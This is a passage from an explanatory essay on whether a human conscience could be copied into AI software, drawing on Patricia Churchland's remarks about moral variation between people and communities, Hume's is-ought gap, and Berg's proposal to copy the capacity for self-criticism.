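Even a perfect copy would reproduce only one person's conscience. In Undark's interview *On Neuroscience and Morality*, Churchland says that people's brains have very similar large-scale wiring, but that temperament and experience lead them to judge differently. Some people are anxious and others enjoy risk, which affects how they deal with others and what they think is wrong. Undark also reports her evidence that political attitudes are 40 to 50% heritable, meaning that genetic differences are associated with nearly half of the variation in attitudes among the people studied. The figure doesn't measure how much genes determine any one person's politics.

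About 1% of people are psychopaths, according to Churchland. An engineer would want to avoid copying one, but she says that brain scans of psychopaths show no hole in the brain and no consistent differences in the activity of particular areas. The engineer would have to choose a donor by their behaviour, and so would need a standard of good behaviour before copying anyone.

Moralities also differ between communities. Churchland told Carroll that a morality that suited the nineteenth-century Inuit would not have suited Paris in the same period. The Inuit lived in small groups on the edge of survival, so losing hunters in fights would have endangered the group. When two men quarrelled, each composed an insulting song about the other. They performed the songs in front of everyone, and then the quarrel had to end. A conscience copied from that community might treat reopening a settled quarrel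 as a grave wrong, which would not suit software that handles customer complaints.

Some differences in moral reasoning have little effect on behaviour. Churchland described a psychologist friend's comparison of children in Vancouver. Children from families long settled in Canada tended to answer a moral dilemma by stating a rule, while first-generation Asian children more often asked for further facts, because the answer depended on them. Churchland thought the two groups behaved much alike in real life. This is a second-hand account of one comparison, but it raises a problem for copying a conscience, since two consciences that agree in daily life might disagree in a situation new to both children.

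Churchland also notes in her slides that norms vary within an individual and conflict with one another. She told Carroll that conscience can fail because someone is too young, tired or scared. A copy would preserve whatever state the donor was in.

Engineers might try to combine copies of many people's consciences. They could let the copies vote, but a survey could collect people's verdicts without copying anything. Averaging the mechanisms would be much riskier. If one person relies on strict rules and another on sympathy, a mechanism halfway between the two might produce judgements that neither would accept.

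If every AI system had the same conscience, none might notice its mistakes. An interviewer for The Next Web asked Churchland whether identical AI systems would lack the differences that lead some people to challenge their society's norms. She said that it was hard to answer without understanding the brain much better, but the danger seems real. A woman who is too ready to excuse theft has neighbours who can argue with her, but if a million systems had her conscience, they would all excuse the same thefts, and asking a second system for its opinion would not help.

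### How people judge and how they ought to judge

A perfect copy would reproduce the donor's moral judgment, including any flaws in it. No brain measurement can settle whether her judgment is flawed. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that facts alone don't establish what people ought to do, because such a conclusion also needs a premise about what is good or right. Knowing what the donor's brain does when she condemns theft therefore doesn't give anyone a reason to condemn theft.

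Churchland broadly agrees. She told Carroll that scientists can't look at how the brain works and announce that utilitarianism is correct, and that a scientist's moral opinion counts for no more than a carpenter's or a fisherman's. She also rejects the advice she attributes to Martin Luther to rely on one's conscience because God will always supply the right answer through it.

She does allow biology a limited role in ethics, which is to show that some rules won't work. For example, parents could not follow a rule that they should boil and eat their first-born babies, because they are too attached to their children. But this limit comes from what human parents can bring themselves to do. Software has no such difficulty with any rule, so copying morality into software would lose even this limited help from biology.

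Berg suggests that engineers also copy the ability to criticise one's own values. This is the best reply available, because the donor wouldn't have to be right about everything, only able to notice her mistakes.

One reader of Berg's proposal thought the ability to reflect on one's values might not need to be copied, because any mind that cared about people in roughly the right ways would probably develop it. The reader also expected different minds to reflect in similar ways but settle on different values. Berg replied that humans are still the only working example of an agent that can explicitly inspect its own values. Both could be right, in which case copying the ability would make the host system reconsider its values without ensuring that it ended up with good ones.

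Self-criticism may also be the hardest part of conscience to copy. Churchland thinks decent people often do well by noticing when to make an exception to a rule. She compares making a moral decision to satisfying many competing demands at once, but says this description explains very little and nobody is close to knowing how the brain does it. Losing her job, reading a novel or arguing with her brother might lead the woman who handed in the wallet to decide that she has been too hard on people who keep what they find. To change for reasons like these, a copied conscience would need access to almost everything its host knew and experienced, which would make it hard to separate the copied part from the host.
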